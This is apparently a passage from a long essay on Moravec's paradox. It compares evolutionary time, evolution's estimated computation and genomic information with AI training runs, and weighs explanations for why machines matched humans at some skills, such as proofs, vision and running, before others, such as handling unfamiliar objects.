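One alternative is to count the years from the first crude version of a skill to the human level. The dates are rough, and for the animal column they run to present-day people:

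| Skill | Evolution | Machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 540 million years since the first well-developed eyes | 62 years, from the perceptron (1958) to networks that equalled trained people at naming photographs (2020) | 9 million |
| Walking and running | 370 million years since the first amphibians | 53 years, from the Japanese walking robot WABOT-1 (1973) to the half-marathon record (2026) | 7 million |
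| Language | About 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees | 56 years, from ELIZA (1966) to ChatGPT (2022) | 110,000 |
| Abstract reasoning | Perhaps 100,000 years, Moravec's own estimate in 1988 | 70 years, from the Logic Theorist (1956) to the Riemann hypothesis (2026) | 1,400 |

Robots cannot yet handle objects as well as humans, so the ratio of evolutionary time to engineering time for this skill is not final. Primates have had about 65 million years to develop it, and engineers have worked on it in robots for 56 years. The ratio is therefore at most 1.2 million, and it falls every year that robots remain below the human level.

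The machine times are all between 53 and 70 years because researchers started on these problems within about two decades of each other and solved several of them recently. The ratios differ mainly because some skills are much older than others. A ratio of ten million therefore mostly reflects how long ago animals began to see and move, and does not measure a general speed at which machines catch up.

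A skill that is hundreds of millions of years old may also have taken far less time than that to evolve. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger (1994) calculated, using deliberately cautious assumptions, that a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye with a focusing lens in fewer than 400,000 generations. For a small animal that breeds once a year, that is under half a million years. The calculation covers the shape of the eye but not the brain that interprets the image.

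### Brooks's chronology

Brooks used a similar list of dates in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) to argue about difficulty. He dated single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates to about 550 million years ago, mammals to 250 million years ago, people in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. If the time since the first vertebrates were a single day, people would appear about six and a half minutes before midnight, and writing in the last second.

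Brooks concluded that moving around and sensing a changing environment must be the hard part of intelligence, because these abilities took up most of evolutionary time. He expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple once they were in place. This was part of his case for building robot insects before machines that reason.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argued that the step from a mouse to a person might be smaller than the step from the AI of 2019 to a mouse. Zador reasoned that the basic layout of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, already existed when the first placental mammals appeared about 100 million years ago. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and their brains seem to use no fundamentally new principles.

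Time is weak evidence of difficulty, however. About 84 per cent of Brooks's 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, and evolution spent most of that time on the chemistry and structure of cells, before there were animals to see or walk. An ability may also appear late because it gave no net advantage earlier. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the evolution of intelligence, explained why large brains are often a disadvantage. A human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, which could otherwise help a person survive a famine or fight off an infection. If half of a species dies every three months, an animal that needs 30 months of learning has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving to finish it.

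### How much computation evolution used

Counting years also ignores the fact that evolution ran an enormous number of experiments at once. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year:

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, that makes 10²⁴ neurons.
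2. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹⁸ neurons between them, so people hardly affect the total.
3. A very simple simulation of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that reproduces its electrical behaviour realistically needs 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many parts would multiply this by another 1,000 to 10,000. Simulating groups of neurons together might instead need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple version.
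4. Fitting a billion years into one year multiplies everything by 10⁹.

They gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each, sped up 10⁹ times, takes 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, which matches the high end. But the low end should be 10³⁴, because the least demanding simulation needs 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which a thousandfold reduction brings down to 1. Getting 10³¹ requires applying that reduction twice.

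The correction strengthens their conclusion that repeating evolution was far out of reach. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as fast about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s would take about 100 years, and reaching 10³⁴ about 120.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. About 10²¹ of them are alive at once, and Cotra assumed that each performs the equivalent of 10⁴ FLOP/s, roughly one operation per second for each synapse. Together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

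10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A computer running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, so Cotra's estimate is close to the corrected low end of the earlier one. The agreement is partly luck, because Cotra counted only nematodes. At one operation per synapse per second, 10¹⁹ insects with a fruit fly's 50 million synapses would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP/s, 50 times as much as the nematodes. This is probably too high, because many insects have much smaller brains, but it shows that the total can easily change by a factor of ten or more.

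Both estimates leave out the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that repeating evolution would mean simulating the environment as well as the brains. Evolution took place in a physical world that already existed, whereas a computer would have to calculate the water, plants and weather. Shulman and Bostrom agreed that copying the world exactly would take far too much computation, but they thought a simpler environment designed to reward intelligence would probably work better anyway.

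Physics sets a very loose upper limit on how much computation evolution could have done. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* discusses an approach Erdil used, which starts from the energy Earth receives from the Sun. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the sunlight that reached Earth over 600 million years could have powered at most about 10⁵⁴ erasures. The limit is loose because nearly all of that energy warmed rock, air and water.

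### Today's training runs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using Epoch AI's database. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no figure, so some companies may have used more. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. But backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its leading models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

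| What is counted | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Thirty years of one human brain (Erdil) | 10²³ to 10²⁵ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution of nervous systems (Shulman and Bostrom, low end corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |

By Cotra's estimate, evolution used about 100 trillion times as much computation as the training of GPT-6 Astra. Animals' brains would have taken about a minute and a half to perform as many operations as that training run. A fair comparison should also count failed and experimental runs, since the figure for evolution includes every animal that died young. Even if these runs used a thousand times as much computation as the largest run, evolution would still have used about 100 billion times as much as they did.

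Epoch AI found that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, but it cannot keep growing that fast for so long. On today's best chips, which perform between 10¹² and 10¹³ operations per joule, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in roughly 2,000 to 20,000 years.

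### Why engineers need not repeat the search

Today's AI systems work despite having used far less computation than evolution. Cotra pointed out in 2020 that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, had trained with less computation than one second of evolution. If machines needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny, jellyfish-like animals with neurons.

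Evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence because it was not directed toward that goal. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers can run computers on electricity, so they do not have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Evolution also keeps producing the same mutations even though they have always been fatal. Cotra adds that the number of animals depends on how many an environment can feed, not on how many a search for better brains would need, and that luck often determines which animals have offspring.

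Training a neural network also extracts much more information from each attempt than evolution does. The number of offspring an animal leaves determines its evolutionary success but gives little information about which of its genes helped. Backpropagation calculates an adjustment for every parameter, using only about twice the computation needed to produce the output. Getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would require running a billion-parameter network a billion more times.

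Engineers can also give a network far more training than an animal can get in its lifetime. Shulman told Patel that a brain as large as a human's should get many millions of years of education under the rule companies use to balance a network's size against its training data. A company can double a network's training for roughly twice the cost, but each extra month of childhood adds to an animal's risk of being eaten.

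In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such shortcuts would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation. For mathematics the saving now looks like at least 14, measured against Cotra's estimate of the computation evolution used. But part of that saving depends on evolution's own results, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution produced. AlphaZero needed no human games, but people still designed its network, search and training method.

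Better methods also mattered more than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at her 2020 forecast, which predicted that AI able to transform the economy would arrive around the 2050s. Cotra had combined several estimates of the computation required, and the one based on evolution made little difference to the date. The forecast's main mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. Over six years, efficiency would grow more than 700-fold at the real rate, compared with about 5-fold at the assumed rate.

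### What genes can hold

Another problem with comparing evolution to a training run is that evolution does not directly set the strengths of an adult's synapses. It can pass on only what fits in the genome, which is too small to specify every connection in a human brain.

In Zador's calculation, the human genome's roughly 3 billion letters, with four possible values each, can hold 6 billion bits, or about three-quarters of a gigabyte. Specifying which of 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that makes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even before recording how strong each connection is.

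The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has just 302 neurons, so specifying each of its roughly 7,000 connections takes only about 8 bits. The whole list would take about 7 kilobytes, while the genome can hold about 25 megabytes.

Erdil concludes that human evolution was more like choosing a network's design and training method than like training the network. On this view, a training run corresponds to a childhood, and the work of AI researchers since the 1950s corresponds to evolution.

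Zador agrees about the arithmetic but emphasizes what animals can do at birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. Genes can produce such abilities without listing every neural connection because a short rule can specify a great many of them. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for example, would describe a grid of any size.

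Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution slowly changes the rules for wiring a brain and each animal learns within its lifetime. When an artificial network starts from random parameters, training must accomplish what both loops do. This may help explain why training GPT-6 Astra took at least 90 times as much computation as thirty years of brain activity, though only a tiny fraction of what evolution used.

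The small size of the genome may be useful. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a 2024 follow-up, suggests that compressing a network's wiring into a much shorter description favours simple circuits that the network can reuse and adapt. Cotra considered whether engineers could exploit this by training a system with only as many adjustable parameters as the genome has bytes, about 750 million. Training it might still take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, because each test of a new learner could last years of simulated life. Cotra also doubted that anyone could soon design such a system, since each parameter would have to control millions of operations at every step instead of the usual 1 to 100.

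### Would we know if intelligence had been a fluke?

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in this argument. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it did. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that we evolved does not by itself show that intelligence evolves easily.

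How serious the problem is depends on how one should reason about one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a coin toss in which God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Afterwards heads is 100 times as likely, because everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails.
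- **The self-indication assumption** adds that your existence favours theories on which more people exist. Tails starts out 100 times as likely, the room number cancels this out, and you end up at even odds.

The self-indication assumption almost rules out the idea that intelligence is a fluke, because there would be vastly more observers if intelligence evolved easily. But it does so with hardly any evidence from biology. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one, which many people find hard to accept.

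With the self-sampling assumption alone, one has to look for evidence that the selection effect cannot produce. Shulman and Bostrom find two kinds.

Some mental abilities evolved more than once. We could not exist unless intelligence had evolved in our own line, but it did not have to evolve in any other. Yet octopuses use tools and have good memories, although our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Elephants also use tools, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution therefore probably did not need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use.

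This evidence has limits. All these animals inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could have been a fluke. Crows and octopuses may also have kinds of brain that could never develop human abilities. And no other species has reached the human level, although this may be partly because the first species to do so makes it harder for a second to follow.

The other evidence is timing. Suppose that intelligence needed n steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. If Earth could support life for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as ours is

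(4.4 / 5.5)ⁿ

This probability is 21 per cent for seven steps but about one in five billion for a hundred, so there were probably only a few such steps. They would also tend to be spread out, so it is very unlikely that more than one fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

The same model weakens Brooks's use of evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated it with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. But in the rare cases where someone opens all five within the hour, those three take about the same time each, because nobody who was slow at any of them succeeds. Human reasoning could likewise have appeared quickly even if it was extremely unlikely.

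In the interview with Patel, Shulman thought the selection effect mattered little for AI. If the lucky step was the first cell or the first neuron, engineers don't have to repeat it, because humans already exist and the engineers are building computers. Shulman also cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This suggests that much of human intelligence comes from having a larger version of the primate brain, along with a long childhood and language, though it doesn't rule out some small but crucial change.

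How unlikely mathematical ability was to evolve no longer matters much in practice, because machines can now prove hard theorems. The same question still matters for skills that machines lack, such as handling unfamiliar objects. The evidence from other animals is encouraging for engineers. Octopuses, crows, elephants and monkeys can all handle unfamiliar objects with very different bodies, so the skill probably did not depend on a single lucky event after the first nervous systems evolved.

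## What the cases share, and whether evolutionary age explains the order

If skills that evolved earlier are harder to build, machines should have reached human level first in the skills that evolved most recently. The table lists ten skills in the order in which machines reached that level.

| Skill | Age in years | Standard and date | Data, simulation or checking | Is the standard disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
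| Checkers | Perhaps 100,000 | Ordinary adult player, about 1960 | Exact simulation, automatic scoring | No |
| Chess | Perhaps 100,000 | World champion, 1997 | Exact simulation, automatic scoring | No |
| Go | Perhaps 100,000 | Top professional, 2016 | The same, plus 30 million positions from human games | No |
| Naming things in photographs | 540 million | Best of five trained people, 2020 | 1.2 million labelled photographs | Yes: people still led on objects other than animals |
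| Conversation | 6 million | Fluent chat on most subjects, 2022 | Hundreds of billions of words | Yes: there is no agreed test |
| Driving | 550 million | Fewer serious crashes than the average driver, January 2025 | Detailed maps, years of test drives | Yes: the average includes drunk drivers, and the cars keep to mapped cities |
| Running | 370 million | Human half-marathon record, April 2026 | Good simulation | Yes: the road was smooth, and stairs still cause trouble |
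| Proving theorems | Perhaps 100,000 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Automatic checking | Only over how much the proof explains |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | 65 million | Not reached | Few recordings, poor simulation of soft things | – |
| Judgement in open-ended work | Perhaps 100,000 | Not shown | No quick check | Yes: there is no agreed test |

The table gives board games, proofs and open-ended judgement the age that Moravec gave for abstract thought. It gives driving the age of the first fish, because driving relies on navigation, which early animals already needed. All the ages are rough. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), for example, dates visual perception from the first mammals instead of the first good eyes, which would cut its age by more than half. The table leaves out the simulated worm and fly because copying a nervous system is not a skill that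 any animal has.

### Moravec's explanation

In a passage of *Mind Children* that Narayanan quotes in AI as Normal Technology, Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive. Natural selection keeps improvements, so skills that animals have needed for longer have had more time to improve. People use these old skills without conscious effort and so underrate them. He called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and thought it felt hard only because people had not yet mastered it.

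On this view, it is harder for engineers to match people at old skills than at young ones because people are much better designed for the old ones. Chess is the clearest example of a young skill. People in general are bad at it, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out, and a computer can play much better than any person without special difficulty.

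One way to test the explanation is to compare the skills in the table two at a time and see whether machines reached the younger one first. This gives 33 usable pairs, if we count photographs and driving as equally old and leave out the pair in which machines have reached neither skill. Machines reached the younger skill first in 19 of them, or 58 per cent, which is not much better than chance.

Even that figure depends on the method of counting. If the three board games count as one skill, the score falls to 9 pairs out of 23. If the standard for mathematics is textbook algebra, which STUDENT could solve in 1964, the score rises to 23 out of 33. The explanation therefore fits the programs Moravec knew in 1988 well, but fits most of what came later badly. Machines learned to identify what photographs show before they could hold a conversation. They also learned to drive and run before they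 proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the physical skill that evolved most recently, handling objects, is the one they still lack.

### Narayanan's objection to the choice of tasks

The score changes greatly with the choice of rows, which illustrates Narayanan's main objection. He sorts tasks into four groups. The first contains tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as football, and the second contains the reverse, such as searching the web. Researchers are interested in the first because they know the goal is possible, and in the second because it offers useful products. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, which programmers handle every day without writing papers about them. They also avoid tasks that look hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered ancient scripts.

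Leaving out the tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can produce the paradox even when the full set of tasks doesn't show it. Suppose that a fair sample of 100 tasks had 40 that were easy for both, 40 hard for both, 10 easy only for people and 10 easy only for machines. Difficulty for people would correctly predict difficulty for machines in 80 of the 100 tasks. But anyone who looked only at the other 20 would find a perfect inverse pattern.

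The objection is sound against the paradox as a general law, but it does not refute the historical observation that robots took hours to pick up blocks while programs on similar computers solved calculus problems. Tasks can also change groups. The Riemann hypothesis was hard for both people and machines until November 2026. Narayanan's safest examples are the thousands of problems called NP-complete, which almost certainly have no fast program that always finds the exact answer. The Unique Games proof strengthened this part of his case by extending such limits to some approximate answers.

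### Closed domains and sudden breakthroughs

Narayanan also argues that machine reasoning succeeded only in closed domains, where somebody can write down all the rules. Moravec had praised STRIPS, a program that could plan how to stack blocks, but such programs failed on real problems. IBM's Watson later did well in narrow demonstrations but failed in less controlled settings. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which believers in the paradox count as hard for machines. If they are right, Narayanan says, reasoning was never easy for machines.

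This is a fair account of the programs of the 1970s, but Narayanan wrote before the proofs of 2026. Mathematics is a closed domain in the sense that fixed rules decide whether a proof is valid, but finding a proof also takes judgement. Narayanan also speculated that a machine might be unable to learn abstract reasoning without everything that animal brains had learned to do earlier. The mathematical results are strong evidence against this, since the models that produced them had no bodies and learned largely from text and from checking their own answers. However, people with bodies wrote the text, so the models may have acquired some of that older knowledge from it.

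Medicine is a harder test because doctors do not work from a complete set of rules. Narayanan suggested that AI could not quickly become superhuman at medical reasoning because it is limited by existing medical knowledge. In an early Microsoft result, a system correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 very hard cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discounts this result because the physicians were generalists and Microsoft had not let them use search engines or ask colleagues.

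In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the physicians did have reference materials. The system was right in 83 per cent of the very hard cases and the physicians in 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 per cent. Evidently a system can use existing knowledge to do much better than a generalist. But the cases were simulated and had known answers, so they were more like a closed domain than a hospital ward is.

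Narayanan's last argument concerns vision, which people no longer cite as a typical hard problem for machines. Performance improved sharply around 2012, although researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s. He concludes that robotics could have a similar breakthrough at any time, and that anyone reassured by the paradox may be unprepared. The change in vision was a little less sudden than this suggests. AlexNet cut the error in the ImageNet contest by about a third in one year, but networks took another eight years to match trained people.

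Something similar may have started in robotics. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks programs that control robots on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of getting the better score on the same test. The best program of October 2024, π0, has about 1,250 points. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has 2,051, so its odds of beating π0 are about 100 to 1. For two years the leader's odds against π0 doubled about every five months, and since September they have doubled about every five weeks. On tasks that need precision, there was no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leader's odds rose 21-fold in the next three months.

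A new program can become much more likely to beat an old one and still fail most of the time. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished one in ten, and each success took about half an hour and cost $115. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year at the recent pace, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The company sells evaluations of robot programs and has an interest in making the field look exciting, and three months is a short period from which to project a year ahead. Even so, the jump between August and November is awkward for Moravec's explanation, because the evolutionary age of precise handling did not change.

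### Newell's remark that the idea was a myth

Allen Newell, one of the programmers of the Logic Theorist, had called the idea a myth five years before *Mind Children* appeared. Newell (1983) was describing a division between two groups of researchers from about 1955 to 1965, though people sometimes cite the remark as an early refutation.

One group of researchers described intelligence with continuous quantities, such as the connection strengths in Rosenblatt's perceptron. Most of them worked in electrical engineering departments and tried to make machines recognise letters, speech and pictures. The other group, which founded AI within computer science, wrote programs that manipulated symbols and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. To these AI researchers, recognising a letter seemed intellectually trivial compared with proving a theorem. "Just because of that," Newell wrote, "a myth grew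 up" that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate, while the abilities people share with other animals were very hard. According to this myth, work on recognition was fundamental and work on problem-solving was secondary.

Newell gave no evidence that the myth was false. He also belonged to one of the two camps, and the myth made his work look like the easy part. More usefully, he pointed out that each group chose the task that best suited its method, with symbols used for theorems and adjustable connection strengths for pictures. Reasoning may have looked easy in the 1960s partly because the people with the best-funded laboratories were using tools suited to it.

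Later events support the view that a task's difficulty depended a good deal on the method, since neural networks descended from the perceptron can now recognise pictures, write essays and find proofs. The proofs of 2026 used both the neural and symbolic traditions. Networks proposed the steps, and Lean, a symbolic program, checked them.

### Erdil's revision

Erdil thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's evolutionary age alone does not explain how hard it is for machines to match. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. Evolution will have produced a design that is hard to match only if the skill is old and doing it better helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Reasoning is too recent, and communicating well gives an animal little advantage if other members of its species do it badly.

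The amount of training data also matters in the theory. Machines can make up for worse learning methods by training on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime. So Erdil expects machines to master a skill early if evolution has done little to improve it, if training data are plentiful, or both.

Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. People judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers differ from everyone else. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. Strong selection for a skill leaves everyone about equally good at it, so the skill looks easy. As a rule of thumb, Erdil proposes that machines should take over a task sooner when there is a wider gap between the typical and the best performer among people with equal training.

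The theory led to specific predictions in December 2024, and two years later most of them look good:

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and the reasoning parts of research: early | Right for mathematics. Claude also led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, by the company's estimate |
| Software: early | Mostly right. By February the best model METR had tested could do tasks of about 14½ hours half the time |
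| Novels, music and digital art: early | Hard to judge without an agreed standard |
| Parts of senior management: early | Little evidence. In a 2025 simulation of a small business, every model sometimes got into trouble it could not get out of |
| Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons: late | Right so far for mechanics and plumbers. In February no robot could assemble flat-pack furniture |

Margondai and colleagues use several tests, including the business simulation Vending-Bench, to argue that people keep an advantage in long tasks, though newer models may well do better.

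Erdil's prediction about mathematics was fairly safe, since one system had already reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prediction about physical work was riskier. Erdil expected any job with high demands on perception and movement to be difficult to automate. Driving makes high demands on perception, yet Waymo's paid rides grew eightfold between May 2024 and February 2026, which is evidence against the prediction in its broadest form. For jobs that need skilled hands, the prediction has held so far.

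Vision also breaks the rule of thumb about variation. Nearly everyone can recognise a cup or a dog, so machines should have been late to learn it, but they matched trained people at naming photographs five years before they won an olympiad gold medal. Erdil can answer that machines had millions of photographs to learn from. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because he can then explain early mastery of an old skill by plentiful data and late mastery by selection.

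Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the theory to about 19,000 tasks in an official database of American jobs. Three language models scored tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four factors, though one of the models managed only about 60 per cent of the tasks. Schaal kept the tasks that at least two models had scored. The factors were:

- how much performance varies between people;
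- how much digital training data exists;
- how far the task depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words;
- how far the brain's methods are better than a neural network's.

A task's score is the average of the four, and an occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with central tasks counted twice. For example, an occupation with one central task scoring 1.5 and one minor task scoring 0.5 has a score of (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 1.17.

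Management, engineering and science scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Because the database covers the whole labour market, the index avoids the selective choice of tasks that Narayanan criticised. But it does not compare how hard tasks are for people with what machines can actually do, which is the test he asked for. The models rated tasks by Erdil's criteria, so the results unsurprisingly agreed with Erdil. Schaal also warns that examples in the instructions may have steered the models towards some of the answers.

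### Explanations without evolution

Several simpler explanations for the order do not involve evolutionary history. The best way to tell them apart is to compare skills that are alike in most respects but that machines acquired at different times.

Faster computers explain why so many skills arrived after 2012. They also explain part of the order in earlier decades, because chess programs ran on supercomputers that other AI researchers could not use. According to a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, apparently written by Moravec and published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, manufacturers were only testing those machines on chess before sending them to nuclear weapons laboratories. The writer estimates that moving all AI equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but might have lost the field 90 per cent of its funding.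 Computing power explains much less of the order today, since the same kinds of chip train models for mathematics, running and folding towels.

**Simulation and room for error.** Comparing running with grasping helps separate the effects of these two factors from that of evolutionary age. Animals ran hundreds of millions of years before primates had hands, so by Moravec's argument running should be the harder skill to build, but machines learned it first. In The Conversation, Fung points out that a runner's task is clear because the track is predictable and the finish line does not change shape. A shirt, by contrast, may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under a towel. Machines also get around in much stranger places than a running track. Rivière and Denain note that the helicopter Ingenuity made 72 flights on Mars, where signals from Earth took too long for anyone to steer it, and that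 thousands of driverless trucks work in mines. Being slightly off course rarely matters in either place.

Comparing handling tasks with one another leads to the same conclusion. When Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at two tasks with rigid objects, moving the beads of an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. When the same body had to load soft laundry into a machine, no model finished with a single piece inside. All three tasks use the hands, so evolutionary age can hardly explain the difference.

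**Familiar surroundings.** Robots have made omelettes in demonstrations, according to Rivière and Denain. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a harder version that no existing system can do, which is to crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. The paper attributes this to training on fixed collections of text, images and video, which give a machine no practice at acting and seeing what happens. This explanation fits robots that learn by imitation, and also robots' success at running, which they practise for themselves in simulation.

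**Hardware.** A human hand has roughly two dozen ways of bending and about 17,000 touch sensors, according to *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Some robot hands bend in more ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but those sensors do not withstand heavy use. Leg hardware has improved more, and Quanta Magazine dates a revolution in the parts that move robots to 2016. Hardware cannot be the whole explanation, because people operating robots by remote control can do much more with the same hands than the robots can on their own. But nobody has shown an operator plumbing a bathroom that way, so better hands may still be necessary for the most skilled work.

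Mathematics and open-ended judgement are equally recent in evolutionary terms, and the same models attempt both, using the same chips and much the same training text. The clearest difference between the two tasks is that a program can check a proof. Models have improved quickly on tests with definite answers. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the best model scored 39 per cent. Models outscored the experts about a year later.

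Progress was slower on GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals judged the results without knowing who had produced them. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human experts on just under half of the tasks, in the same year that models won olympiad gold medals. Margondai and colleagues report that performance had roughly tripled since the previous generation of models, so the gap has probably narrowed since. The contrast between GDPval and the olympiads is strong evidence that being able to check work quickly matters, though without quick checks it is also harder to know how well the models are doing.

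**Investment.** Money and effort clearly matter, and they may account for some of the recent jump in robotics. Playground found that a language model's skill at programming usually predicts its skill at controlling robots. But GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robots far better than its programming scores would suggest, and Playground suspects that companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure planned to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film their chores. That is about 150 times what the text generated for the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost at public prices, although training the model behind the proof cost far more. Investment is also partly a result of progress, because companies put money into problems that look close to being solved.

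### Why age and data are hard to separate

Evolutionary age may still matter indirectly, because old skills tend to leave few records for a machine to learn from. People write down what they have to think about, such as the steps of a proof, but hardly anyone describes how to tighten their fingers when a glass begins to slip, and most people could not if they tried. Vision is an exception, because people took billions of photographs for other reasons, and it was the first old skill that machines acquired. This account predicts the same broad pattern as Moravec's without assuming that old skills are harder to learn.

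Figure's recordings could help decide between the two explanations. At the rate they were growing in September 2026, a year would add 18 million hours, more than 1,000 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If robots trained on this much footage learn to handle unfamiliar objects, a shortage of examples was probably the main obstacle. If they still do worse than the four-year-old, Erdil's view that evolution gave brains better ways of learning such skills will look much stronger, although the robots might also do worse because film of someone's hands does not record what the hands felt.
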